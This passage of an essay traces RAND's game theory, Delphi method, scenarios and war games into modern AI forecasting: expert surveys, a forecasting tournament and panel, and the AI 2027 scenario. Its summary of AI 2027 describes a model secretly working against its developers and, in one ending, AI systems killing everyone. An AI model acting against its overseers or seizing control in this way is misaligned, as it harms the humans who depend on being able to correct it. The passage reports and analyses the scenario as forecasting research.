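The history gives her less support. Air Force officers had planned to hit Soviet military targets since the early 1950s, and their desire for more weapons did not depend on game theory. Wohlstetter's team made its case for protected bombers by comparing costs and losses. Hitch found game theory disappointing, and Dalkey's *Games and Simulations*, written at RAND in 1964, described a "prevailing pessimism" about such work. Schelling, the strategist who did most with the theory, used it to argue for arms control and for weapons that would not tempt anyone to strike first. Strategists with very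 different policies adopted his language of stability, which suggests that they often chose the policy first.

So game theory could justify either position, depending on the payoffs. Amadae's complaint is better read as a warning about habit. An analyst who learned the Prisoner's Dilemma first and hears officials talk about a race may assume that game's payoffs without asking whether the other side would rather win than be safe.

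### The nuclear analogy

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons extends well beyond game theory. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international agreements, and domestic safety rules.

Most of the scholars in the review reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. They add that, unlike with nuclear weapons, private companies lead the work, software is hard to monitor, progress is fast, and there has been no Hiroshima to persuade governments of the danger. Many are sceptical of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Controlling advanced chips as governments control uranium has more support, because chips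 are physical objects and few companies can make them. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can skip the expense of training it.

Hatz argues that the analogy is still useful because nuclear history provides a vocabulary for strategic problems, examples of what to avoid, and precedents for bold proposals. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, when both superpowers were vulnerable to nuclear attack and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A country that hopes to negotiate about AI while keeping a permanent lead should expect its rivals to refuse, as the Soviet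 Union did.

The review's conclusion is favourable partly because of how Hatz chose the works. Each had to draw on nuclear history and make recommendations about AI, so the review was unlikely to include writers who thought the comparison useless. Hatz also counts it as a benefit when scholars discover that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Such a discovery can be useful, but if failed comparisons count in the analogy's favour as well as successful ones, it is hard to see what would count against it.

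## How did the Delphi method lead to surveys about when AI will arrive?

How much an AI race matters depends on how soon very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a disaster. Nobody can measure either, so people ask experts. RAND's analysts did the same when they needed numbers about nuclear war, and they developed the Delphi method to do it more carefully. AI researchers borrowed the method and its name in 1973. Most later surveys of AI experts kept the questionnaire but dropped some or all of the steps meant to improve the answers. Experts in the 1960s expected intelligent machines much too soon, while experts in the 2020s have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would progress on tests.

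### Seven experts and a bombing plan

In RAND's early years, some of its staff studied how to combine the predictions of horse-racing tipsters. Newspapers printed new predictions every day, and the staff could check them against the results within 24 hours, which was impossible with predictions about nuclear war.

In 1951 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer put a question about nuclear war to seven experts: four economists, a systems analyst, an electronics engineer and a specialist in how well targets withstand bombs. FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* explains that they asked how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by three-quarters. Each bomb would be about the size of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. The work stayed secret for a decade. Dalkey and Helmer described it publicly in *An Experimental Application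 of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), where they gave its aim as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. The experts answered anonymously in rounds and gave reasons for their estimates, and the organisers chose what to pass on between rounds. Organisers of later Delphi studies usually took the median final answer as the group's view.

According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the experts' first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their final ones from 167 to 360. The highest estimate went from a hundred times the lowest to about twice the lowest. Nobody knows whether the final estimates were more accurate, because the Soviet Union never attacked.

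Helmer later put more pressure on people with unusual views. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the organisers work out the range that holds the middle half of the answers, then ask only the people whose answers fall outside it to defend them or reconsider. This may bring out a good reason that only one person has thought of, but it also makes holding an unusual view more work.

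### Forecasting the world of 1984

The method became well known through a much larger study. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked experts to forecast developments up to fifty years ahead. Theodore Gordon was a rocket engineer who consulted for RAND. He and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people per panel returned each one.

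In the first round, members of the science panel listed inventions they thought the world needed and could have within fifty years. The organisers reduced these to 49. In the second round, each member gave the probability that an invention would arrive in various periods, and the organisers worked out the year by which that person thought it had an even chance of arriving. For reliable weather forecasts, the median year was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988. The organisers counted this as a consensus, and in the third round they asked only whether anyone strongly disagreed. The panel was still divided on 39 inventions, and the organisers pursued the 17 they thought most deserved it.

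The organisers asked the automation panel when there would be a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, a question that closely resembles those in modern surveys. In the third round, the median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. For the last round, the organisers explained that the machine only had to respond to questions in printed English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000.

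| Forecast | Date the panels gave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, effective birth control, such as a pill | 1970 | Women in many countries were using the pill by then |
| Automatic language translators | Early 1970s | Good general ones took until the 2010s |
| A permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | None yet |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No fusion power station yet |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Machines could not even read such a test in ordinary English until language models appeared, about thirty years later |
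| A world population of 5.1 billion | 2000 | About 6.1 billion |

RAND has looked back on the study more kindly. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, counts automatic translators among the predictions that came true, but they arrived decades late, and a planner who had relied on the predicted date would have made bad plans. Bauman does count the population forecast as a miss, because the panel expected 8 billion people by 2100 and the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020.

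The space panel's members agreed closely about the next fifteen years. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that space specialists then expected to keep. People who rely on the same timetable will agree, but they will all be wrong if it slips. Crewed flights past Mars and Venus were also supposed to happen by 1984, but the American government cut the space budget after reaching the Moon.

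The war panel's median was a 10 per cent chance of another major war within ten years. For a war within 25 years, Gordon and Helmer give 25 per cent in their summary and 20 per cent in the text. No such war came, but that does not show the forecast was wrong, since an event with a 10 per cent chance usually does not happen. The panel expected a war to grow out of a political crisis or a smaller war in 82 per cent of cases and to begin with a surprise attack in only 7 per cent. Ten years earlier, Wohlstetter's team had worried mainly about surprise attack.

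The war panel also shows how a median can mislead. Gordon and Helmer asked members how much the chance of war would fall if governments vigorously pursued the measures each member favoured. The panel's median estimate of the chance of war in the next ten years fell by 75 per cent, but the typical member cut their own estimate by only 25 per cent. Both figures can be right because the median may come from a different member after the estimates change.

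### Knowledge or conformity?

When Gordon and Helmer asked a panel the same question again, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. This may be because the experts learned from one another's reasons. But the panel's membership had also changed, and the organisers had reworded questions and dropped several on which the experts strongly disagreed. On the IQ question, the range shrank as the organisers made the test easier to understand and perhaps to pass. Gordon and Helmer admitted most of this, and thought they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions.

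To find out whether feedback makes people more accurate, researchers need questions with known answers. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports ten experiments with 14 groups of students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions of fact that could be checked in an almanac. Anonymous feedback usually made a group's estimate more accurate, while face-to-face discussion usually made it less accurate. Dalkey attributed the harm from discussion partly to the most talkative people, who have a large influence on a group but seldom know more than the others.

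Some of the advantage of asking a group comes from arithmetic and doesn't need any feedback. Suppose a group's median guess is 200 and the true answer is 300. Everyone who guessed below 200, about half the group, is further from the truth than the median is. Wherever the truth lies, the median is at least as close to it as half of the individual guesses, so it is safer than picking one expert at random, though it may still be far off.

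*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) notes that most of the convergence in such experiments happens between the first and second rounds. This speed may suggest conformity, since people can move towards the median as soon as they see it but would probably need longer to weigh up each other's reasons. But it doesn't prove mere conformity, because moving towards the median is often sensible for somebody who knows little about a question.

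Almanac questions are also an easier test of Delphi than forecasts, because somebody in the group may remember the answer, such as the length of a river. In 1971 researchers tested eight groups on short-range predictions and found that Delphi worked at least as well as it had on almanac questions, but a similar test of thirty-year forecasts would take thirty years.

The fiercest attack on the method came from RAND itself. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a report for the Air Force, examined about 150 studies and judged them by the standards that psychologists apply to questionnaires and experiments. Harold Sackman made several complaints:

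- Organisers had no consistent way of deciding who was an expert, and in many cases experts' answers looked just like laymen's.
- Vague questions produced ambiguous results.
- Panellists gave snap judgements on complicated issues.
- Agreement came from "manipulated group suggestion" and was not a real consensus.
- Researchers had published hundreds of Delphi studies and almost no serious criticism of them.

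Sackman concluded that governments and companies should drop conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it.

Defenders replied the next year. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor but thought Sackman had confused bad uses of the method with the method itself. Joseph Coates argued that people turn to Delphi when they have no adequate theory or data, and that it should not be judged as a scientific instrument. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), a handbook with chapters by Dalkey and Helmer, described Delphi broadly as a way to organise communication within a group.

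If Delphi's purpose is to help people think, as Coates replied, a wrong date matters little, but a date from a Delphi study then has no special authority. Gordon and Helmer had already given a better defence in 1964, when they argued that the same objections apply even more strongly to less systematic ways of collecting opinions. Sackman had deliberately not compared Delphi with other forecasting methods. Dalkey's experiments did compare it with meetings, and they suggest that Delphi usually does better. They do not show that anyone should trust its forecasts about the year 2000.

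Dalkey did not want unanimity. In *Delphi*, his introduction to the method, he treated a spread of final opinions as normal, and he meant anonymity to reduce the pressure to conform. He also found that groups that disagreed more in the first round tended to make larger errors. *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), by the mathematician Roger Cooke, seems to contradict this. Cooke found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed on questions whose answers later became known. Both results could be true, since Dalkey compared hard questions with easy ones, while Cooke compared panels. Anyone who wants to use disagreement as a warning should probably measure it before the feedback starts, because feedback brings the answers closer together.

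### AI researchers forecast their own field

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) applied the Delphi method to AI in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. Two of the four worked at Lockheed and two at the Stanford Research Institute. They thought that machines were still far from the complexity of human thought, so they drew up a list of hypothetical products that AI might make possible. They then asked AI experts to estimate when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would go on sale, and to judge whether its uses were possible and desirable. The study is a documented borrowing of RAND's method. Asking about products was a good choice because people can more easily agree on whether a product is on sale than on whether a machine is as intelligent as a person.

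Firschein and colleagues also printed the results of a poll from 1972, the earliest known survey of experts on human-level AI. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that 27 per cent expected this within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later than that. The first group was wrong, since no such computer existed in 1992. Most people would say the second group, whose range ended in 2022, was wrong too, though that is more debatable.

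Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the subject until 2005. AI researchers' early predictions had failed, so few of them discussed human-level AI as a realistic prospect for the coming decades. This left a gap between Delphi and today's surveys. People who were worried about AI started surveying experts again, largely because they wanted to know how much time was left. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Among the 170 people who replied, the median estimate was a 50% chance by 2040.

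### Polling thousands of researchers

The best-known polls since then are by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group, and her colleagues there and elsewhere. In 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. They repeated the poll in 2022, and again in 2023 with authors from six conferences and journals. Response rates ranged from 15 to 21 per cent.

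The researchers asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about when this would be feasible, not when employers would replace people. The dates below come from averaging all the respondents' probabilities.

| Poll | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
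|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Respondents' dates for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation were about seventy years apart in 2023 and more than a hundred in 2022. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The people who answered the two questions were similar, so most of the gap must come from the wording. Respondents also gave later dates when the researchers named a year and asked for a probability than when they named a probability and asked for a year. If a small change in the question moves the answer by decades, the respondents can't have had a firm date in mind.

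The estimates also changed abruptly. The estimated date for AI to be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time, and many respondents seem to have been reacting to a product anyone could try.

In 2023 Grace and her colleagues also asked about extinction. The median respondent put a 5 per cent chance on future AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power for humanity. When they asked other respondents about the same outcome through humans failing to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. But describing a way for something to happen often makes it seem more likely. People who quote either figure should at least include the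 question.

These polls have very little in common with Delphi. Respondents answer privately, as in Delphi, but only once, and they don't see the other answers or the reasons for them. This keeps them from conforming to the group, which is an advantage, but it also keeps them from learning from it. The surveys are more like large opinion polls than anything from RAND.

### A tournament for experts and superforecasters

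The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, used a method closer to Delphi in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. By the institute's count, the 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The term "superforecaster" comes from the forecasting tournaments of the 2010s that Jason Matheny, now RAND's president, managed.

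Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in teams and could revise them. Each team at first had only one kind of participant, and later teams were mixed. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The tournament kept Delphi's rounds and feedback but replaced the organisers' summary with open argument, a kind of discussion that Dalkey thought would do harm.

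It defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median forecasts for such an event by 2100 as a result of AI were:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

After months of argument, the AI experts still thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. This counts against the idea that rounds and feedback always make people agree. In the bomb experiment, the organisers controlled what each expert saw and nobody had a side to defend, whereas people in the tournament could find many others who already shared their views. The continued disagreement is perhaps a sign that participants did not simply conform, but it also shows that two groups of capable people saw each other's best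 arguments and were not convinced. It is also unclear whether a figure such as 0.38 per cent means anything for an event without precedent.

### A panel that keeps answering

In 2025 the institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions about once a month for three years. For the round on science, Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes. The round also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The panel is much broader than Grace's group, and most of its experts do not build AI systems.

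One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved at the time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of 60 per cent among experts. The most confident quarter gave 81 per cent and the least confident quarter gave 30 per cent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Across all the questions, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

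The institute misreported the answers to another question. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But the question had asked what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match, so a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23 per cent of the others to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the mistake, as comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record. Wladawsky-Berger had already repeated the figure as a probability. Gordon and Helmer's complaint about ambiguous questions still applies sixty years later.

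In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines this as a system on sale that beats 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. Panel members forecast whether and when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

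People often quote the 2050 date without the condition. The typical expert gives the condition an 80 per cent chance of being met and, if it is, AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050, which makes the overall chance only 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). This date is rough because it combines medians that may belong to different people.

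The panel's date is also later than the 2047 date in Grace's last poll, although the machine in the panel's forecast would not have to do physical work. The panel's broader mix of experts may explain the later date, and so may the requirement that a majority agree.

Gordon and Helmer noticed in 1964 that forecasts varied more for events expected further in the future. When the median forecast put an event N years away, the middle half of the forecasts ran from about two-thirds of N to five-thirds of N. For an event 24 years after 2026, their rule gives 2042 to 2066, close to the experts' range of 2039 to 2065. The match may be a coincidence, because the 1964 range measured disagreement between people and the 2026 range measures a typical person's own uncertainty. But it may also mean that people forecast distant dates using a rule of thumb that depends little on what they know about AI.

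| Survey | Anonymity | Rounds | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi at RAND | Yes, towards the other experts | Several on one question | Summary of answers and reasons |
| Polls of AI researchers | Yes | One | None |
| 2022 tournament | Partial, since teams debated online | Several | Open argument |
| 2025–26 panel | The institute publishes group results | New questions, with a few repeated | Published results between rounds |

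The panel most resembles Delphi when it repeats a question. In 2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked people to rate, on a ten-point scale, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Of those who answered both times, 74 per cent stayed within one point of their first answer. Those who moved further were more likely to go up than down. The institute published the first results between the two surveys, so the group's answers may have influenced people as well as nine months of news, and the data can't separate the two effects.

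### How have the forecasts done?

The experts have recently underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI on several other tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well across 38 questions, on AI and other topics, that had been resolved by mid-2025. Their short-term record therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's figure for extinction.

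AI progress caught up with the standing panel's forecasts even faster. METR, the evaluator that studied reward hacking, estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. When the 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected the record to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. By December 2026, AI agents were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although "often" is a looser standard than 80 per cent.

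In November 2026, 14 months into the 15-year Millennium Prize forecast, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. This early result doesn't make a forecast of 60 per cent by 2040 wrong. But if the experts had thought it equally likely in any year, their 60 per cent would imply a chance of about 7 per cent by November 2026. The same calculation gives about 12 per cent for the most confident quarter and 3 per cent for the least confident. Many of them probably expected AI to improve with time, so their real figures for 2026 may have been lower still.

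Judging forecasts this way is biased, because a forecast that something will happen in 2040 can be proved too slow in 2026 but can't be proved too fast until 2040. The early successes therefore make experts look more pessimistic about AI progress than a complete record might. The tournament's questions with fixed dates in 2024 and 2025 avoid this bias, and forecasters still underestimated AI's scores.

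Tests are also where AI has advanced fastest. The researchers Grace polled in 2016 expected machines to write a good high-school essay by 2026 and to drive a truck by 2027. Language models could write the essay by about 2023. Driverless trucks carry freight on some American roads, but people still drive nearly all trucks. The surveys' most widely quoted dates are about jobs, and those dates may not be too late even though the experts' dates for tests were.

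## What can a scenario or a war game tell us about AI?

A survey can estimate when very capable AI will arrive, but it doesn't cover who would control it or how governments would respond. People write scenarios and play war games to explore those questions. RAND's analysts did both in the 1950s to study how a nuclear war might start. Scenarios and games are good for finding problems that nobody had thought of, and people who play a serious game often become more cautious. But these methods provide weak evidence of how likely an event is, as RAND's most famous scenario writer admitted.

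### Herman Kahn's scenarios

In 1961 Kahn co-founded the Hudson Institute, and a few years later he turned from nuclear war to the long-term future. A commission on the year 2000, formed in 1965, asked him for a baseline of likely and possible developments that its members could argue from. Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener compiled five years of Hudson's work into *The Year 2000* (1967), which made Kahn the leading figure in futurology.

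In an essay on method, Kahn wrote that his descriptions of future worlds should stretch the imagination, bring out the main issues, let people try out packages of policies, help them talk to one another, and help them recognise a new kind of crisis when it came. He did not list prediction as a purpose. He compared the work to describing the important horses in a race without picking a winner. A horse could be important because it would probably win or because a bet on it would pay spectacularly if it did, so even a long shot might deserve a description.

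The simplest of these descriptions was the "surprise-free projection", which carefully extends present trends and assumes that nothing astonishing interrupts them. Kahn and Wiener did not think this was likely. They wrote that over several decades, the most surprising outcome might be "an absence of surprises". They explained that among a thousand possible futures, the surprise-free one might have a chance well below 1 in 100 and still be more likely than any other. It served as a standard case that people could vary or disagree with.

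They also thought long-range study suited some subjects better than others. A planner can look decades ahead in city planning or pollution, which depend on large, slow trends, but nobody can project in the same way the particular chain of events that an international crisis depends on.

Kahn was not entirely consistent. He wrote that a scenario "ought not to be used as a predictive device", but on the same page he called plausibility a great virtue in a scenario. Another problem with his position is that if a scenario is never a prediction, nobody can check it afterwards and find that it was bad.

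### Marking the list for 2000

*The Year 2000* included a checkable list of 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener called very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes an assessment of the list that Richard Albright published in 2002. Albright had eight experts mark each item from 1 (a remarkable success) through 3 ("not yet") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 per cent of the items had an average mark of 2 or lower, which counted as a pass. The experts gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to the home, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, digging with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence.

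Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each item, and that they would agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Their agreement could mean something weaker than expecting 90 of the items to happen. But they then listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies chances between one in six and five in six. Muehlhauser reasons that the items on the first list must have had better chances. If Kahn and Wiener accepted 90 items and gave each a chance of at least five in six, they should have expected 75 or more to come true.

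They were probably overconfident, but it is hard to know whether 45 per cent was a good score for the time, because nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same items. Some items were too vague to mark, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The pass mark was also stricter than it looks. If seven of the eight judges gave an item a 2, because the innovation had arrived, and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the item failed. The exercise marked only a list of inventions, so it can't show whether Kahn's scenarios were useful.

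### Two Cold War games

In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists each built a political-military game, an exercise in which people act as governments or other parties in an unfolding crisis. Both groups called theirs the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs the two games from RAND's archives.

The mathematicians, led by Olaf Helmer and Alexander Mood, hoped to test strategies by running them through fixed rules and comparing the results. Helmer was happy for political experts to help set up the model, but he wanted no further intuitive judgement once play began. A player was to act something like an "analogue computer", taking in the state of the world and producing decisions.

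Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and other social scientists objected that the mathematicians had only hidden the judgement inside the rules, because somebody still had to decide what a strike or an alliance was worth. So they designed a game that centred on judgement.

| | Mathematicians' game | Social scientists' game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Jointly managed 19 simplified countries | Specialists played the leaders of particular governments |
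| Moves | Fixed rules for trade, alliances, sabotage and war | Anything the referees thought a government could really do |
| Secrecy | Players could see one another's boards | Moves went to the referees, who might leak them or spread false reports |
| Nuclear war | Several times | Never, in four rounds |

The social scientists also had a committee called "Nature", which introduced events outside any government's control, such as famines and the deaths of important people. Their fourth round, in April 1956, took nearly all the working time of 13 people for a month. Three State Department officers played, and Kahn was one of the consultants. The players learned things they probably would not have learned from a set of equations. A Soviet team that behaved peacefully did more to divide the Western allies than threats might have done, and the French changed position so often that they exasperated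 the American team.

In one round of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union began by dropping hydrogen bombs on each other, and the player in charge of an imaginary Middle East then occupied both countries. Emery thinks the players were quick to use the bomb because the game was too abstract to engage their feelings. Players in the social scientists' game reported a "crushing responsibility", and people whose published work had called for bold policies became careful.

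The players' reports support Emery, but the rules probably mattered too. Except at the heaviest level of attack, a country that struck before being hit could destroy half the enemy's capital and 30 per cent of its population. If it was hit first, its own attack that year destroyed only 30 per cent of the capital and 15 per cent of the population. A player who wanted to win therefore had a good reason to strike first, whatever the player felt about it. In the other game, every team except the American one had to do what it thought its real government would do. No government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so playing their roles accurately would have been enough to produce restraint.

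The social scientists' version was the one that spread. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, recommended it for teaching, for trying out a strategy before it was tested in real events, and for finding questions that needed research. A RAND colleague took the game to MIT, where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield adopted it. Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, a lecture at the Army War College, admitted that people still found it odd for grown men to play such games. In 26 games of this type between 1958 and 1972, players used nuclear weapons in only two.

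The argument between the two divisions never really ended. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) describes the objections to both kinds of game. One is that a free-form game proves little because nobody can repeat it exactly. The other is that a game with rigid rules keeps players from exploring anything its designers left out. People who design games about AI also have to choose between free-form play and rigid rules.

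### How *AI 2027* was written

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known scenario about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content with three colleagues, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. They said their goal was "predictive accuracy", which Kahn had disclaimed for his scenarios. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. For 2025 and 2026, they relied heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are short games played around a table, and on comments from more than a hundred people.

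The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains AI systems to do AI research. By January 2027 its newest model can triple the speed at which the company improves its algorithms. A Chinese rival is some months behind, and Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their latest model is working against them, and the news leaks. The story then splits according to whether a small committee of executives and officials decides to keep using the model.

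- In the "race" ending, the committee keeps going because it is afraid of losing to China. The AI systems eventually kill everyone.
- In the "slowdown" ending, it returns to a weaker model whose reasoning people can follow. Humans keep control, but very few of them hold most of the power.

The scenario uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights to rate OpenBrain's security. Its connection to RAND's games is less direct. The group lists war games among its sources and compares its work to the American military's games about Taiwan, so it draws on a general practice that RAND's social scientists helped to start.

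### A likely story in ten steps

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. Each step sounds likely, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent.

The writer has picked the most likely version of the story, since each version that differs from it at only one step has a chance of under 3 per cent. Even so, the writer's version will be wrong about nine times in ten. Kahn and Wiener meant this when they wrote that a projection could be "most probable" and still "quite improbable".

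A writer who always chooses the most likely next event will also tend to date the ending too early, because a step can run over by far more than it can finish ahead of time. If each step takes one month when it goes to plan and six months when it doesn't, the story as written finishes in ten months. But the average step takes two months (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6), so the average finish is at twenty months. Kokotajlo's group has explained that 2027 was the single most likely year when it published and that its median dates were somewhat later, which is what one would expect from a scenario written this way.

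Critics can misuse the same arithmetic by treating the chance of the full story as the chance of its ending. A scenario can get most of its plot wrong and still be right about the ending. If the ending depends on only three of the ten steps, its chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, even though the full story has a chance of 11 per cent.

### How the dates have held up

The AI Futures Project uses its scenario as a benchmark. After some months, it checks whether events are following roughly the same course and estimates how fast they are moving compared with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, put the pace at about 65 per cent of the scenario's. At that rate, a year in the scenario takes about a year and a half.

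In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward their forecasts for an "automated coder" in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because new models could handle longer programming tasks than the group had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace of progress to 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's.

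By November, one important measure was ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had until then given this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

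Other people revised their forecasts too. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI could come as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected similar changes of mind, along with replies from many sceptics.

The scenario's year therefore looks more plausible at the end of 2026 than it did at the beginning. But the claim that AI is ahead of the scenario rests on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The group is also grading its own scenario, and the result depends on which measures it includes. In August it dropped some old predictions from the calculation and found that public interest in AI, as measured by the survey it had chosen, had hardly changed.

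The scenario has done worse on politics than on technology. Its section on early 2026 was titled "Coding Automation", and coding agents did spread quickly in those months. The mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", described the Chinese leadership merging the country's AI research and building an enormous datacentre beside a nuclear power plant. By August the group had seen no sign of this and counted the section as a miss. The scenario did better on the gap between American and Chinese models, which it put at about six months and one index measured at four.

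Kahn and Wiener would not have been surprised, since progress in AI is a broad trend and a decision by the Chinese leadership is a single event. But the Chinese programme matters a great deal to the plot. OpenBrain's committee is tempted to keep using a dangerous model because China is close behind and trying hard. If China tries less hard, the committee has less reason to take that risk, even if AI advances on the scenario's schedule.

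### *AI 2040*

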